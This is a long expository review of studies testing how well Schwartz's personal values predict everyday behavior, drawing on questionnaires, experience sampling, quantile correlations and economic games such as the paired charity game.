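Stimulation was still among the best predictors, and tradition still ranked in the upper part. Hedonism and power, which Bardi and Schwartz had placed in the middle group, now predicted behavior about as well as tradition or better. Achievement changed the most, as it had been only marginally related to its acts in 2003, but its correlation of .36 in the four countries matched that of self-direction of thought. Security and conformity stayed near the bottom, except that societal security predicted behavior considerably better than personal security.

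Benevolence, another of the four weak values in 2003, also seems to have moved up. The two kinds of security are the only values Schwartz names for which the model explained less than 10 percent of the variance in the related acts. His average of 16 percent implies that tolerance and the two forms of benevolence together averaged just under 15 percent. That would put benevolence near the middle of the 19 values, at least when the model takes opposing values into account.

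Some of these changes come from splitting values into narrower ones. The SVS score for tradition combined respect for customs with humility, and the newer questionnaire separates them. Tradition correlated .42 with traditional acts, and humility correlated .19 with humble acts. The narrower tradition score was still well below the broader score's .62 in 2003, even though narrower scores should predict better. Universalism combines a fairly good predictor, concern for nature, with two weaker ones. A researcher who used only the ten broad values would see a single middling correlation for universalism.

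The lower peak is easier to explain by the way the researchers measured behavior. The top correlations in 2003 came from students who rated their own acts, whereas half of each behavior score in 2017 came from someone else. But the later study also used other acts, another questionnaire and people from four countries, so its results can't show how much each change contributed. For the same reason, the rise of achievement may reflect better items more than any difference between the people who took part. (Schwartz and colleagues also used these data to test whether normative pressure and gender affect the strength of the relations.)

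### When the questions about behavior come first

Schwartz and colleagues varied the order of the questionnaires in a pilot study. The correlations between values and behavior were higher when people answered the behavior questions first.

One explanation is that people partly infer their values from what they remember doing. A woman who has just reported that she often gives clothes to needy families then reads about someone who wants everyone to be treated equally. She may decide that this person is very much like her because she has just been thinking about giving the clothes. Her answers would agree, but her value rating would reflect her recent acts as much as it explained them. That would fit Fischer's view that behavior influences values.

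A participant who is asked about her behavior before her values might adjust her value ratings to appear consistent. Or thinking about concrete acts may help people understand what an abstract goal means for them, which would make their value ratings more accurate. Partners' ratings could help separate these possibilities. If asking about behavior first also raised the correlation between a person's values and the behavior their partner reports, the value ratings probably became more accurate. If it raised only the correlation with self-rated behavior, a wish to appear consistent would be the more likely explanation.

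Researchers can avoid most of the problem by asking the two sets of questions months apart. In *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, Vecchione (2022) measured the values of 187 Italians in July 2020. In November, he measured their values again and gave them 24 EBQ items about the previous three months. He left out acts that the pandemic had made difficult, such as going to the movies, and combined the values into four broad groups.

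| Group of values | Correlation with its acts, values measured in July | Correlation with its acts, values measured in November |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | .40 | .36 |
| Self-transcendence | .37 | .45 |
| Conservation | .49 | .50 |
| Openness to change | .38 | .48 |

Values measured about 100 days earlier predicted conservation and self-enhancement acts as well as values measured in the same session. For the other two groups of acts, the correlations were .08 to .10 lower. Some of that difference could come from answering both questionnaires together, but people's values may also have changed between summer and autumn. Either way, most of the relation does not depend on what people happened to remember a few minutes earlier. However, people can hold a flattering view of themselves for longer than 100 days, and Vecchione had no partner ratings to check for this.

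### The same questionnaires in southwest China

Participants in the four-country study lived in Europe and the United States, where many of the acts in the EBQ are familiar. Yang and colleagues used a Chinese translation in southwest China with participants from 31 ethnic minorities. Assistants from minority areas took questionnaires home to relatives and friends during a national holiday, and two teachers handed out questionnaires in class. About three-quarters of the participants were students, and all participants rated only themselves. The researchers changed one act, replacing bubble baths and massages with showers and music as examples of sensual pleasure.

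Eleven of the 19 values correlated most strongly with the acts corresponding to them, compared with 18 in Russia. The sizes of the correlations depend heavily on the method of calculation. Yang and colleagues first estimated latent correlations, which are what the correlations would be if the scores contained no random error. They later predicted each set of acts from people's ordinary scores while controlling for gender. The table compares some of the results with those from the four countries.

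| Value | Four countries | China, latent correlation | China, coefficient from ordinary scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | .48 | .66 | .45 |
| Power: resources | .49 | .74 | .41 |
| Achievement | .36 | .79 | .45 |
| Conformity: rules | .26 | .72 | .46 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | .29 | .80 | .34 |
| Security: personal | .21 | .29 | .15 |
| Face | .31 | .15 | .07 |
| Self-direction: action | .37 | .07 | .03 |

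In southwest China, the coefficients from ordinary scores average .30 over all 19 values, slightly below the average for the four countries. The latent correlations average .53, and a reader who saw only that number might think that values guide behavior more strongly there than in Europe and the United States.

The latent correlations may also be too high because the researchers calculated them from uncentered scores. People who give high ratings to everything would then push all the correlations upward. This seems to have happened. For example, valuing independent thought correlated .51 with following rules but only .39 with acts of independent thought. Values correlated negatively with opposing acts in only 27 percent of the cases where the theory predicted it.

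Yang and colleagues mention the lack of centering, but they also propose a cultural explanation, that the Confucian ideal of the Golden Mean leads Chinese people to seek a middle way between conflicting goals instead of choosing one side. That may be true, but the data can't support it until someone repeats the analysis with centered scores. If the negative correlations then appeared, the apparent middle way would be a result of how people fill in questionnaires.

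The cultural explanation is more convincing for the values that did not predict the acts meant to express them. Acting independently was the only value without a significant latent correlation. One of its items is ignoring a good idea to choose for oneself, which Yang and colleagues say many Chinese people would consider stubborn. The items for face have a similar problem. They cover worrying over gossip and feeling offended when someone questions one's competence, while the Chinese idea of face has more to do with receiving respect and praise from others. A person could care deeply about that and rarely worry about gossip. Yang and colleagues have since compiled a version of the EBQ with acts drawn from Chinese life.

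## Ordinary acts that were not chosen to express values

Researchers chose the acts on the lists described so far because each one seemed to express a value. Such lists would leave out much of daily life, such as washing dishes, taking the bus and looking things up online, which people do for many reasons. A value that predicts only hand-picked acts may have little to do with how people spend an ordinary week.

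*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies in Poland that started from acts instead of values. The first used a ready-made inventory of activities, and in the second people described in their own words what they had just been doing.

### An inventory of 209 acts

The Oregon Avocational Interest Scales are an inventory of 209 acts, from making a bed to going to a casino. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg designed it to cover the main activities of everyday life, and personality researchers had already used it. For each act, people choose one of five answers, from "never in my life" to "more than ten times in the past year".

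Psychology students gave the questionnaires to relatives, friends and acquaintances, and 703 people aged 16 to 72 answered everything. They reported their acts first and completed the 57-item PVQ about two weeks later, which made it harder for them to match one set of answers to the other. Skimina and colleagues centered the value scores. They also held age and gender constant, because otherwise a correlation between stimulation and parties, for example, might only show that young people score high on both.

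With 19 values and 209 acts, there were 3,971 correlations, most of which Skimina and colleagues call "quite weak". Only six were above .30. Five of these were between tradition and religious acts, and the sixth was between self-direction of thought and buying books. The table shows some typical results.

| Act | Tradition | Self-direction: thought | Hedonism | Universalism: nature | Security: societal | Benevolence: caring |
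|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said a blessing at a meal | .36 | .04 | −.20 | .04 | .14 | .07 |
| Bought a book | .05 | .32 | −.11 | .03 | .05 | .02 |
| Got drunk | −.11 | .04 | .26 | −.04 | −.11 | −.05 |
| Changed a habit to help the environment | .07 | .06 | −.08 | .25 | .07 | −.05 |
| Gave money to charity | .13 | .06 | −.12 | .10 | .13 | −.01 |
| Cooked a meal | .11 | .07 | −.09 | .05 | .07 | .04 |

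Among people of the same age and gender, someone in the upper half for valuing tradition has about a 62 percent chance of being in the upper half for saying blessings. For valuing societal security and giving to charity, the chance is 54 percent.

Surprisingly, both forms of benevolence correlated −.01 with giving to charity. Benevolence concerns people one knows, so perhaps it shouldn't predict gifts to strangers. Universalism should, but the form of it that concerns the welfare of all people correlated only .05 with giving. Tradition and societal security correlated more strongly with giving, possibly because of religion. Nearly nine in ten participants believed in God, almost all of them Roman Catholics, and people who rated these two values highly also prayed and went to church more often. Churches collect for charity, so churchgoing may explain some of the giving.

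Even in this unselected list, acts that correlated positively with one value often correlated negatively with values on the opposite side of the circle. Getting drunk correlated positively with hedonism and stimulation (.21) and negatively with conformity to rules (−.19). Listening to religious programs had the highest correlation with tradition (.37) and a negative correlation with hedonism (−.25). These results support the trade-off model better than the EBQ results do, because nobody chose these acts to fit the circle.

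As in 2003, though, some of the strongest correlations involve acts that nearly restate the value, such as a blessing at meals for tradition.

### Which values left a trace

Skimina and colleagues looked at the ten acts most closely related to each value and judged whether those acts made sense together. They found a clear pattern for four values: self-direction of thought, stimulation, tradition and concern for nature. They found a weak pattern for six others, which were self-direction of action, hedonism, the two forms of power, societal security and conformity to rules. They found none for the remaining nine, which were achievement, face, personal security, interpersonal conformity, humility, tolerance, concern for all people and both forms of benevolence.

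This partly repeats the 2003 ranking, in which stimulation and tradition were also the best predictors and achievement and benevolence were among the worst. But the groups depend on judgment as well as the size of the correlations. Skimina and colleagues call the pattern for hedonism weak and the pattern for stimulation clear, even though hedonism had stronger correlations at both ends of the scale.

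Skimina and colleagues also made no predictions in advance, so they could explain almost any result. People who cared more about nature were slightly more likely to hunt or fish (.14), which they interpret as enjoying nature. If the correlation had been negative, they could have attributed it just as plausibly to a wish to protect animals. Their interpretation of the results for power is more persuasive. People who valued dominance did less ironing, bed-making, cleaning, cooking, dishwashing and care of potted plants, with correlations between −.13 and −.17. The same result for six similar chores is less likely to be due to chance than a single correlation, and gender can't explain it because the analysis held gender constant.

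Poor measurement of the values doesn't explain the missing patterns. The three items for self-direction of thought had a reliability of .59, but the value still had some of the highest correlations in the study. The benevolence scores were more reliable, at .76 and .78, and predicted almost nothing.

### Adding up ten acts

A set of acts usually correlates more strongly with a value than a single act does, so Skimina and colleagues also combined the ten acts most closely related to each value, after reversing those with negative correlations. For single acts, the average size of the ten correlations ranged from .11 for caring benevolence to .27 for tradition and self-direction of thought. For the combined scores, correlations ranged from .25 to .45 and averaged .32, or .37 without the adjustment for age and gender.

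The average of .32 is close to the .34 that Schwartz and colleagues found with acts chosen to express values, but it doesn't show that values predict ordinary acts about as well. Schwartz and colleagues fixed their sets of acts before they saw the data, whereas Skimina and colleagues picked the best ten of 209 acts and then tested the combined score on the same people. Any coincidence that helped an act into the top ten therefore also raised the correlation for the combined score.

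Combining the ten acts that correlate most strongly with a value can produce a correlation by chance alone. For a rough calculation, suppose a value is unrelated to all 209 acts. In a sample of 703, the observed correlations will still typically differ from zero by about .04, and the ten largest will average about .09. A score that combines those ten acts will correlate about .28 with the value if the acts are unrelated to one another, or .20 if they correlate .10 with one another.

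For the weakest values, chance could have produced most of the combined correlation. The ten acts for caring benevolence include writing poetry, using public transportation, surfing the internet, *not* reading books about fashion and *not* checking stock prices. These look more like chance results than expressions of the value, although Skimina and colleagues suggest that people who care about their families avoid risk and self-absorption, which might explain some of them. The combined score correlated .31 with the value, but the correlation would probably be much lower in a new sample.

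For tradition, by contrast, the highest single correlation is nearly ten times the typical chance error, and seven of the ten acts are religious practices. Adding the acts together raised the correlation from an average of .27 to .45, a proportionally smaller increase, because people who do one tend to do the others, so each further act adds less information.

Researchers could remove the bias by choosing the ten acts in one half of the sample and computing the combined correlation in the other half. They could also group acts by similarity, without looking at values. *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure* (Skimina, 2020), a dissertation that combines four articles on these data, describes an analysis that grouped acts by similarity. It sorted 131 of the acts into 20 groups, such as gardening and religious practices, and sorted those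 groups into two large categories, active leisure and home activities. Schwartz's four broad groups of values predicted the two large categories better than the 19 narrow values did. Broad and narrow values predicted single acts and small groups of acts about equally well.

### Whether the list left out the important acts

Skimina and colleagues suggest that the inventory may explain the weak results. It covers pastimes well but contains few acts from work or education and none that involve cooperating or quarreling with other people. People mostly show ambition at work and kindness to friends and relatives, so the inventory may have missed much of the behavior that expresses these values.

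This explanation is convincing for achievement, whose strongest positive correlations here were with browsing clothes on eBay and downloading music (.16 each). In the four-country study, where the acts chosen for achievement included working hard and impressing a boss, the correlation was .36. The explanation is less convincing for humility and personal security, which correlated only about .20 even with the acts researchers had chosen to suit them in the four-country study.

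Benevolence is harder to judge. The inventory includes some things people do for their families, such as cooking, cleaning the house and reading comics to a child, and both forms of benevolence correlated below .10 with all of them. But the answer scale may have hidden a stronger relation. Its highest answer is "more than ten times in the past year", so a father who cooks every evening and a student who cooks once a month give the same answer. The scale therefore measures daily acts worst, which is a serious weakness in a study of everyday behavior. Skimina and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit very frequent acts.

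Evidence from another list of acts suggests that concern for others does predict behavior when the acts involve other people. In *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, Myyry, Helkama and colleagues (2021) asked 758 students in Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland and Portugal whether they had done various morally relevant things. They grouped the acts that tended to occur together, which produced four categories of helpful acts, wrongs against people one knows, antisocial acts and secret wrongdoing. The more students prioritized self-transcendence over self-enhancement, the more helpful acts they reported. Both this contrast and the one between hedonism and conformity were related to all three kinds of wrongdoing.

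So the gap in the Polish inventory probably explains part of the weak results for benevolence and universalism. However, Myyry and colleagues designed their list to be about morality, and more than four-fifths of their participants were women studying psychology or social science. We can't use their results to judge how much these values matter in an ordinary day, most of which raises no moral question.

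### What matters to people while they act

The second Polish study avoided the problem of incomplete lists by having people describe their activities themselves. Its 374 participants were mostly in their twenties, and 79 percent were women. For a week, a phone app prompted them seven times a day, at random times between 9:30 a.m. and 9:30 p.m., a method psychologists call experience sampling. At each prompt, they wrote what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and said whether they had chosen to do it. They then rated, from 1 to 4, how important nine goals had been to them during the activity, such as enjoying themselves (for hedonism) and avoiding danger (for personal security).

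These ratings measure value states, the priorities people have during a particular act. The PVQ measures their general priorities, which Skimina and colleagues call value traits. Value states can change within minutes, but value traits change slowly. When Vecchione measured the same Italians' values in July and again in November, the two sets of scores correlated between .71 and .78.

Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, used all 13,873 reports from this study to test Schwartz's argument that values form a circle because a single act can't easily serve opposing goals. If so, the circle should appear in the ratings people give while acting. It did for acts they had chosen freely, but not for acts imposed by other people or circumstances. This makes sense, because a person who has no choice about an act can't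 use it to favor one goal over another.

The values that people ranked highest in general, however, were often not the ones that mattered most during their activities. The 2018 study concludes that value states depend more on the situation than on a person's general priorities. The dissertation adds that ratings varied more from moment to moment within the same person than between people. Helping strangers was the goal that people least often rated as very important during an activity, but many people who sincerely value everyone's welfare go through an ordinary day without meeting a stranger who needs help.

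The 2019 study examined which activities went with which value states, using only freely chosen acts (9,416 from 369 people). For each value, Skimina and colleagues selected the acts during which its rated importance was at least two standard deviations above its average. No rating for hedonism or power over resources was that high, so for those two values they took the top 5 percent. They sorted the selected acts into 88 kinds of activity. For some common activities, the table shows the value most often linked to each one, and that value's share of all the strong links between the activity and the nine values.

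| Activity | Value most often important | Share of strong links |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | Hedonism | 49% |
| Sleeping | Power: resources | 49% |
| Traveling by car, bus, tram, train or plane | Security: personal | 44% |
| Preparing for school | Achievement | 43% |
| Cleaning and washing clothes | Benevolence: caring | 36% |
| Working | Universalism: concern | 36% |
| Cooking | Benevolence: caring | 27% |
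| Physical activity | Achievement | 20% |

Most of these results are unsurprising, but the links between sleep and gaining wealth and between work and helping strangers are odd. Skimina and colleagues attribute both to the wording of their questions. They measured power over resources by asking how important it was to "gain some advantage for yourself", and people evidently counted a good night's sleep as an advantage. The question about helping someone they did not know seems to have suggested duty in general, since it tended to go with the same activities as doing what others expect. Using one short question per value saves time when people have to answer seven times a day, but it makes misunderstanding more likely.

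The shares also don't measure how common these concerns are, because they leave out every journey during which no value was unusually important. Of 156 strong links between travel and a value, 44 percent were to personal security, but the percentage of travelers who were thinking about danger may be different.

### Why a value felt during an act does not predict it

People connected many of the ordinary activities in the table with a value, but they rated the values after they had acted, with the act in mind. The table therefore does not show that values guide everyday behavior, because predicting an act requires knowing something about the person beforehand.

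The act may also have caused the value state. Hardly anyone boards a bus to avoid danger, but a passenger may well think about danger once the bus is on a fast road. The study doesn't record what people decided not to do, either. A woman who stays home because traffic frightens her isn't counted among the travelers, even though concern for safety influenced her behavior more than that of anyone on the bus.

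The difference shows up where both Polish studies cover the same activity. In the first study, people who valued stimulation were somewhat more likely to go running (a correlation of .13) or join an exercise program (.14), while valuing achievement correlated only .04 with either. In the second, people were twice as likely to say that achievement was especially important during physical activity as to say that stimulation was. A wish for excitement may get people to the gym, where seeing others lift heavier weights makes them competitive.

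Prayer is another example. People who rated tradition highly prayed more often, with a correlation of .34, whereas caring benevolence correlated only .01 with prayer. Yet people sometimes reported that helping those they cared about was very important to them during religious practices. Skimina and colleagues suggest that they were praying for their families. If so, caring about one's family can shape what people pray about without making them more likely to pray.

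Caring benevolence was the value people most often found important while cooking or cleaning, but in the first study it correlated only .04 with cooking and .08 with cleaning. People may cook out of love for their families without loving them any more than people who don't cook. An activity can also serve opposite values for different people, and these differences cancel out in a correlation.

### Predicting a week of acts from a questionnaire

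The phone study can properly test prediction because participants completed the PVQ before the week began. In *Explaining everyday behaviours and situational context by personality metatraits and higher‐order values*, Skimina and Cieciuch (2020) examined whether people's general values and personality traits predicted which activities they would report. The data included working and studying, which the inventory had missed.

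Values predicted what people did, but the effects were small. According to Skimina's dissertation, the contrast between openness to change and conservation was the most useful predictor. People who prioritized openness reported more traveling, shopping and listening to music. Those who put more weight on conservation or self-transcendence reported more housework and religious practice. The inventory study had found similar relations, so these relations are better supported than results that appeared only once.

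The small effects weaken the argument that missing areas of life explain the first study's poor results, but they don't refute it, because a week of prompts covers little of a person's life. Each prompt covers 15 minutes, so even someone who answers all 49 describes only about 12 hours. The prompts have about a one in six chance of catching a two-minute online donation made during the app's active hours, so many generous people will look the same as stingy ones in the data.

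Skimina attributes the small effects to this short period. Adding up many occasions of the same act should help for the same reason as adding up different acts. Suppose that whether a person picks the more adventurous option on a single occasion correlates .10 with stimulation, and that choices on different occasions correlate .05 with one another. The formula used earlier for sets of acts then gives a correlation of .38 between the value and the total over 50 occasions. The inventory has this advantage because it covers a whole year, but it relies on people's memory. The phone reports are made sooner after the act, but there are few of them.

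In the dissertation, values predicted ordinary acts about as well as personality traits did, even though traits already summarize behavior and so might be expected to do better. On the inventory, values did better than the Big Five, the most widely used set of traits, and about as well as a newer set of six called HEXACO. Ordinary acts are therefore hard to predict from any general description of a person, not just from values.

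Later phone research has followed people for longer. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, combined the PVQ with a week of phone reports on three occasions, five to seven weeks apart. The sample shrank from 449 people to 293 and then 218. They compared how values can conflict between people, as when those who care more than others about excitement care less than others about safety, and within one person, as when she cares less about safety at the moments when excitement matters most to her. The values fitted Schwartz's circle both between and within people, for traits and for states, though with some deviations each time, and the patterns were stable across occasions.

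These results concern how values are arranged and do not show whether value traits influence behavior through value states. Skimina and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a situation brings a relevant value to mind, more strongly in people who generally rate that value highly, and that this momentary concern then affects what they do. For example, a driver who puts security first would worry sooner than other drivers on a wet road and slow down more. Testing this would require measuring drivers' general values in advance, their concern as the rain starts, and their speed afterwards.

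## Whether a value's importance strengthens its link to behavior

Bardi and Schwartz suspected that benevolence predicted behavior less well than power partly because benevolence is more popular, and people feel pressure to act on values that their whole group prizes. In 2022, Lee and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite, that values are more closely linked to behavior when they are more important.

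### The normative-pressure explanation

The argument from 2003 has four steps:

1. When most members of a group consider a value important, or regularly do the things that express it, the group comes to expect those things of everyone.
2. People tend to do what their group expects, even if they care little about the value themselves.
3. Those who care little about the value therefore act much like those who care a lot.
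4. A correlation depends on differences between people, so the value correlates less with behavior than it would without the pressure.

Suppose an office collects money for a colleague's wedding present. Ines is fond of her colleagues and Jonas isn't, but both give ten euros because everybody does. Nobody minds whether they go climbing at the weekend, and only Ines goes because only she enjoys excitement. Across many such offices, benevolence would hardly predict who gives, while stimulation would predict fairly well who climbs.

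People often comply with norms, but it is less clear that a value's popularity measures the pressure to act on it. Self-direction of action was the fifth most important of the 19 values in Yang and colleagues' Chinese sample, but a group can't easily press its members to make up their own minds. People may also do something often because it is easy or necessary, not because anyone expects it.

### Tests in five countries

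If the explanation is right, the values with the highest average importance should have the weakest links to behavior. Researchers test this by ranking the values by average importance and by the strength of the link, then correlating the two rankings. They can also use the average frequency of the acts in place of average importance. The explanation predicts a negative correlation in both cases.

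Schwartz and Butenko tested this prediction in their Russian study, and it failed. Schwartz and colleagues repeated the test in the four-country study. Yang and colleagues also repeated it and reported no significant correlation. They gave no figure, but the ranks they list for the 19 values give a correlation of about −.3.

| Sample | Rank correlation between a value's importance and the strength of its link |
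|---|---|
| Italy | −.57 |
| Southwest China | About −.3 |
| United States | −.25 |
| Poland | .02 |
| Russia | .48 |

With only 19 values to rank, a correlation has to reach about .46 in either direction to be statistically significant. Italy's and Russia's results both do, but Russia's is in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The other three are too imprecise to provide much evidence. The American figure, for example, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.6 to +.2. But the Russian result is hard to dismiss as a weak version of the Italian one, and it agrees with the earlier failure in Russia.

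The frequency of the acts doesn't support the explanation in China either. In Yang and colleagues' ranks, the correlation between how common a behavior was and how closely it was linked to the matching value is about +.4. This is not significant, and it is in the opposite direction from what the explanation predicts. Following rules was the most common kind of behavior in their study, and it had one of the closest links to the matching value.

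Even the Italian result might reflect the spread of the ratings rather than norms. When nearly everyone rates a value highly, the ratings bunch together near the top of the scale, and this narrower spread lowers the correlation with behavior. In Yang and colleagues' sample, power over resources had the lowest average rating (3.40) and a standard deviation of 1.07, while caring benevolence averaged 4.99 with a standard deviation of only .71. Suppose one extra point on either value changed behavior by the same amount, and other influences on behavior varied equally. If power over resources then correlated .40 with its acts, caring benevolence would correlate only .28 with its own. A test of normative pressure would have to correct for this difference in spread, or ask people directly which acts others expect of them.

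### Gender and strict norms

Expectations also differ for men and women, so gender might change how closely values match behavior. Yang and colleagues describe one version of this idea, based on work by Sonia Roccas and others. In this version, people think harder before doing something that doesn't fit their gender role, and this deliberation gives their values more influence. Power should then predict behavior better among women, and benevolence better among men.

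The evidence for any such effect is weak. Schwartz and colleagues tested 19 values in four countries, and gender made a significant difference in seven of the 76 analyses. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about four significant results, and seven or more about 9 percent of the time if the analyses were independent.

In southwest China, the links were stronger among women for four of the 19 values (both kinds of self-direction, hedonism and personal security), which is less likely to be a coincidence. But gender made no significant difference for either kind of power or either kind of benevolence, the values for which the theory predicts one. The four values that did differ had some of the weakest links in the sample, so combining men and women may have hidden a modest relation among women.

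Countries also differ in cultural tightness, meaning how strict their norms are and how little they tolerate people who break them. Pressure to follow norms should weaken the influence of values most in tight countries, but differences in tightness did not explain Schwartz and colleagues' results.

That failure is hard to interpret because researchers disagree about which countries are tight. Myyry and colleagues compared two indices. One uses citizens' perceptions of how strict norms are, and it classes Portugal as tight and Estonia as loose. The other infers tightness from how little people in a country differ in their values, norms and behavior. Of the four countries in the study, Estonia is the tightest on this second index and Portugal the loosest. The second index is also poorly suited to this purpose, because it partly measures the similarity between people that tightness is supposed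 to explain.

People in tight countries may not even respond more to norms. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* reports no stronger response there in a large cross-cultural experiment on climate change. But the experiment tested deliberate attempts to influence people with norms, which may work differently from expectations that people have grown up with.

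### What Lee and colleagues found

For each value separately, Lee and colleagues examined whether its relation to behavior differs between low and high levels of importance. An ordinary correlation can't show this because it summarizes the relation across everyone in a single number. Splitting people into high and low groups would also work poorly, since each group would have fewer people and a narrower range of scores.

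Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) used the quantile correlation, which they explain in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*. It starts from quantile regression, which fits a line to a chosen percentile of an outcome instead of its average. Suppose a large group of people rate tradition from 1 to 5 and also score from 1 to 5 for how often they keep customs. Among people with the same tradition score, we find the people at the 20th and 80th percentiles for keeping customs.

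| Tradition score | Customs score at the 20th percentile | Customs score at the 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The customs score rises by .2 for each point of tradition along the lower line and by .9 along the upper one. We then reverse the procedure, taking people with the same customs score and finding the 20th and 80th percentiles of their tradition scores. Suppose these lines have slopes of .45 and .40. The quantile correlation is the square root of the product of the two slopes for the same percentile:

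√(.2 × .45) = .30 at the 20th percentile, and √(.9 × .40) = .60 at the 80th.

If the two scores followed a joint normal distribution, the result would be the same at every percentile, and the ordinary correlation would leave out no information. In the example, the result differs greatly between percentiles, and the ordinary correlation would not show this.

Lee and colleagues computed correlations between values and self-reported everyday behavior at nine percentiles of a value's importance, using a large and varied sample. For most values, the correlations rose with importance. Lake and colleagues give figures for tradition from another of their studies, which related people's values to their behavior one and two years later. The correlations were .63 after one year and .66 after two at the 90th percentile of importance, compared with .22 and .20 at the 10th.

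The pattern also appeared for behavior that depends heavily on circumstances, such as the share of people's spending that goes to clothing and footwear. Income, work and growing children limit that choice. Spending on clothing also doesn't restate a questionnaire item, although people still reported it themselves.

### Whether importance really makes the difference

Lake and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. A strong motive should affect behavior in many situations, whereas circumstances easily get in the way of a weak one. Acting on a value may also strengthen it. Someone who observes every holiday, for example, may come to care more about tradition and so observe the next one. In that case, the high correlations would partly reflect the influence of behavior on values, as Fischer proposed.

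If important values are more firmly held, they should change less over time. Lake and colleagues tested this with 2,875 Australian adults who reported their values in 2017 and again in 2019. Participants saw 21 sets of five values and picked the most and least important value in each set. The table shows how closely their answers in the two years matched for some of the values.

| Value | Ordinary correlation | 20th percentile | 80th percentile |
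|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | .66 | .37 | .90 |
| Achievement | .61 | .33 | .90 |
| Conformity: rules | .58 | .34 | .80 |
| Power: resources | .57 | .25 | .92 |
| Benevolence: caring | .51 | .50 | .50 |
| Security: societal | .47 | .45 | .50 |

Stability rose with importance for 17 of the 20 values in this questionnaire. It hardly rose for personality traits, which 2,424 of the participants also reported. The average ordinary correlation over the two years was .55 for values and .75 for traits, but at the 80th percentile the averages were .77 for values and .74 for traits.

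A quantile correlation at any percentile, including the 80th, uses the whole sample, not just the people who value something most. A steep upper line can mean that people who value something highly differ more in what they do. In the invented example, behavior scores range from 1.8 to 5.0 between the two percentiles for people with a tradition score of 5, but only from 1.0 to 1.4 for those with a score of 1. It would therefore be easier to guess the behavior of someone who doesn't care about tradition than of someone who does. Caring about tradition may be necessary but not sufficient for keeping many customs.

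The questionnaire's scoring may also produce part of the pattern. Scores run from .25 to 4, and a value that someone picks equally often as most and as least important gets a 1. The scale therefore has 3 points above the neutral score and only .75 below it, so the same difference in people's choices usually produces a larger difference in scores at the top.

Suppose that taking logarithms undoes the stretching, and that the logged scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of .6 and correlate .60 over two years. The logged scores would then be equally closely related at every level, but the quantile correlation of the original scores would still be about twice as high at the 80th percentile as at the 20th. That is close to the results for several values in the table. The effect should be smaller for correlations with behavior if only the value score is stretched. A threefold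 difference like the one for tradition is harder to explain this way.

Lake and colleagues partly answer this concern. When people in the same sample rated each value on an ordinary scale, neighboring values also correlated more strongly at high levels of importance. They did not repeat the two-year stability test with these ratings, and call for more research with other measures.

### How both claims can hold

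The normative-pressure explanation is about differences between values, while Lee and colleagues compare levels of importance within a single value. The invented correlations below fit both.

| Value | Average importance | Link to behavior at low importance | Link to behavior at high importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Low | .30 | .55 |
| Benevolence | High | .10 | .30 |

Each value's link to behavior is stronger when the value is more important to a person. Benevolence is more popular than power, but its link to behavior is weaker at both levels of importance. Both findings can hold because "high" importance means high compared with other people, so someone at the 80th percentile for power may still care more about benevolence.

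The two explanations are harder to reconcile than the two findings. If strong motives withstand circumstances, the values that most people put first should predict behavior best. Benevolence and security had the highest average importance among the Australians, but they were the exceptions in Lee and colleagues' study because their links to behavior did not clearly strengthen with importance. Lee and colleagues attribute the exception for benevolence to normative pressure, which leads people to behave kindly whether or not kindness matters much to them. Lake and colleagues extend this explanation to security.

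This would make the two claims complementary, but Lee and colleagues used norms to explain exceptions they had already seen, and direct tests of normative pressure mostly failed to support the explanation. Norms should affect conformity to rules more than almost any other value, yet its stability rose from .34 to .80, like that of most values. The exceptions could also arise because many people's scores for benevolence and security are probably close to the maximum of 4, which leaves little room for the upper line to rise.

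A better way to study social pressure is to compare people who differ in how much they care about others' expectations. According to *The Link Between Personal Values and Frequency of Drinking*, Lönnqvist and colleagues found that self-transcendence values were less closely related to altruistic behavior among people who valued conformity highly. People who care less about conforming feel freer to act on how much or how little they care about others. This supports the idea that compliance can hide the influence of values, without assuming that people feel pressure to act on popular values.

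## Choices observed in games with money at stake

In most questionnaire studies, the same person reports both the values and the behavior, and may want the two to match. Roccas and Sagiv point out that people appeal to their values, not their traits or interests, to justify their actions as worthy. In research they describe, students and adults rated their satisfaction with their own values above 4.3 out of 5, and saw those values as closer to their ideal self than their personality traits were.

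Even a small bias toward flattering self-reports can raise a correlation considerably. Suppose the true correlation between valuing benevolence and helping people is .20, and a wish to appear kind, unrelated to either, accounts for 15 percent of the variance in people's reports of each. The two reports will then correlate at .85 × .20 + .15 = .32.

Economic games remove this bias from the measure of behavior. Players choose between sums of money for themselves and for others, the rules fix what each choice costs, and the researcher records the choice.

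### The paired charity game

In *To compete or to cooperate*, Sagiv, Sverdlik and Schwarz (2011) designed two games played for money. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) describes the rules of one, the paired charity game, and reports giving it to language models. Each player starts with 15 shekels (about $3.50) and either keeps or contributes them. Contributing gives 15 shekels to an anonymous partner and another 15 to a social cause the player chooses. If Karin and Leo are paired and both have this choice, there are four possible outcomes.

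| | Leo keeps | Leo contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Karin keeps | Karin 15, Leo 15, causes 0 | Karin 30, Leo 0, causes 15 |
| Karin contributes | Karin 0, Leo 30, causes 15 | Karin 15, Leo 15, causes 30 |

Whatever Leo does, Karin ends up 15 shekels richer if she keeps her money, so a player who cares only about her own money should always keep it. But Karin may also care about money that goes to her partner or the cause. Let *p* be the value to her of a shekel for her partner and *c* the value of a shekel for the cause, both relative to a shekel of her own. Keeping the money is worth 15 to her and contributing it is worth 15 × (*p* + *c*), so she should contribute if *p* + *c* is greater than 1.

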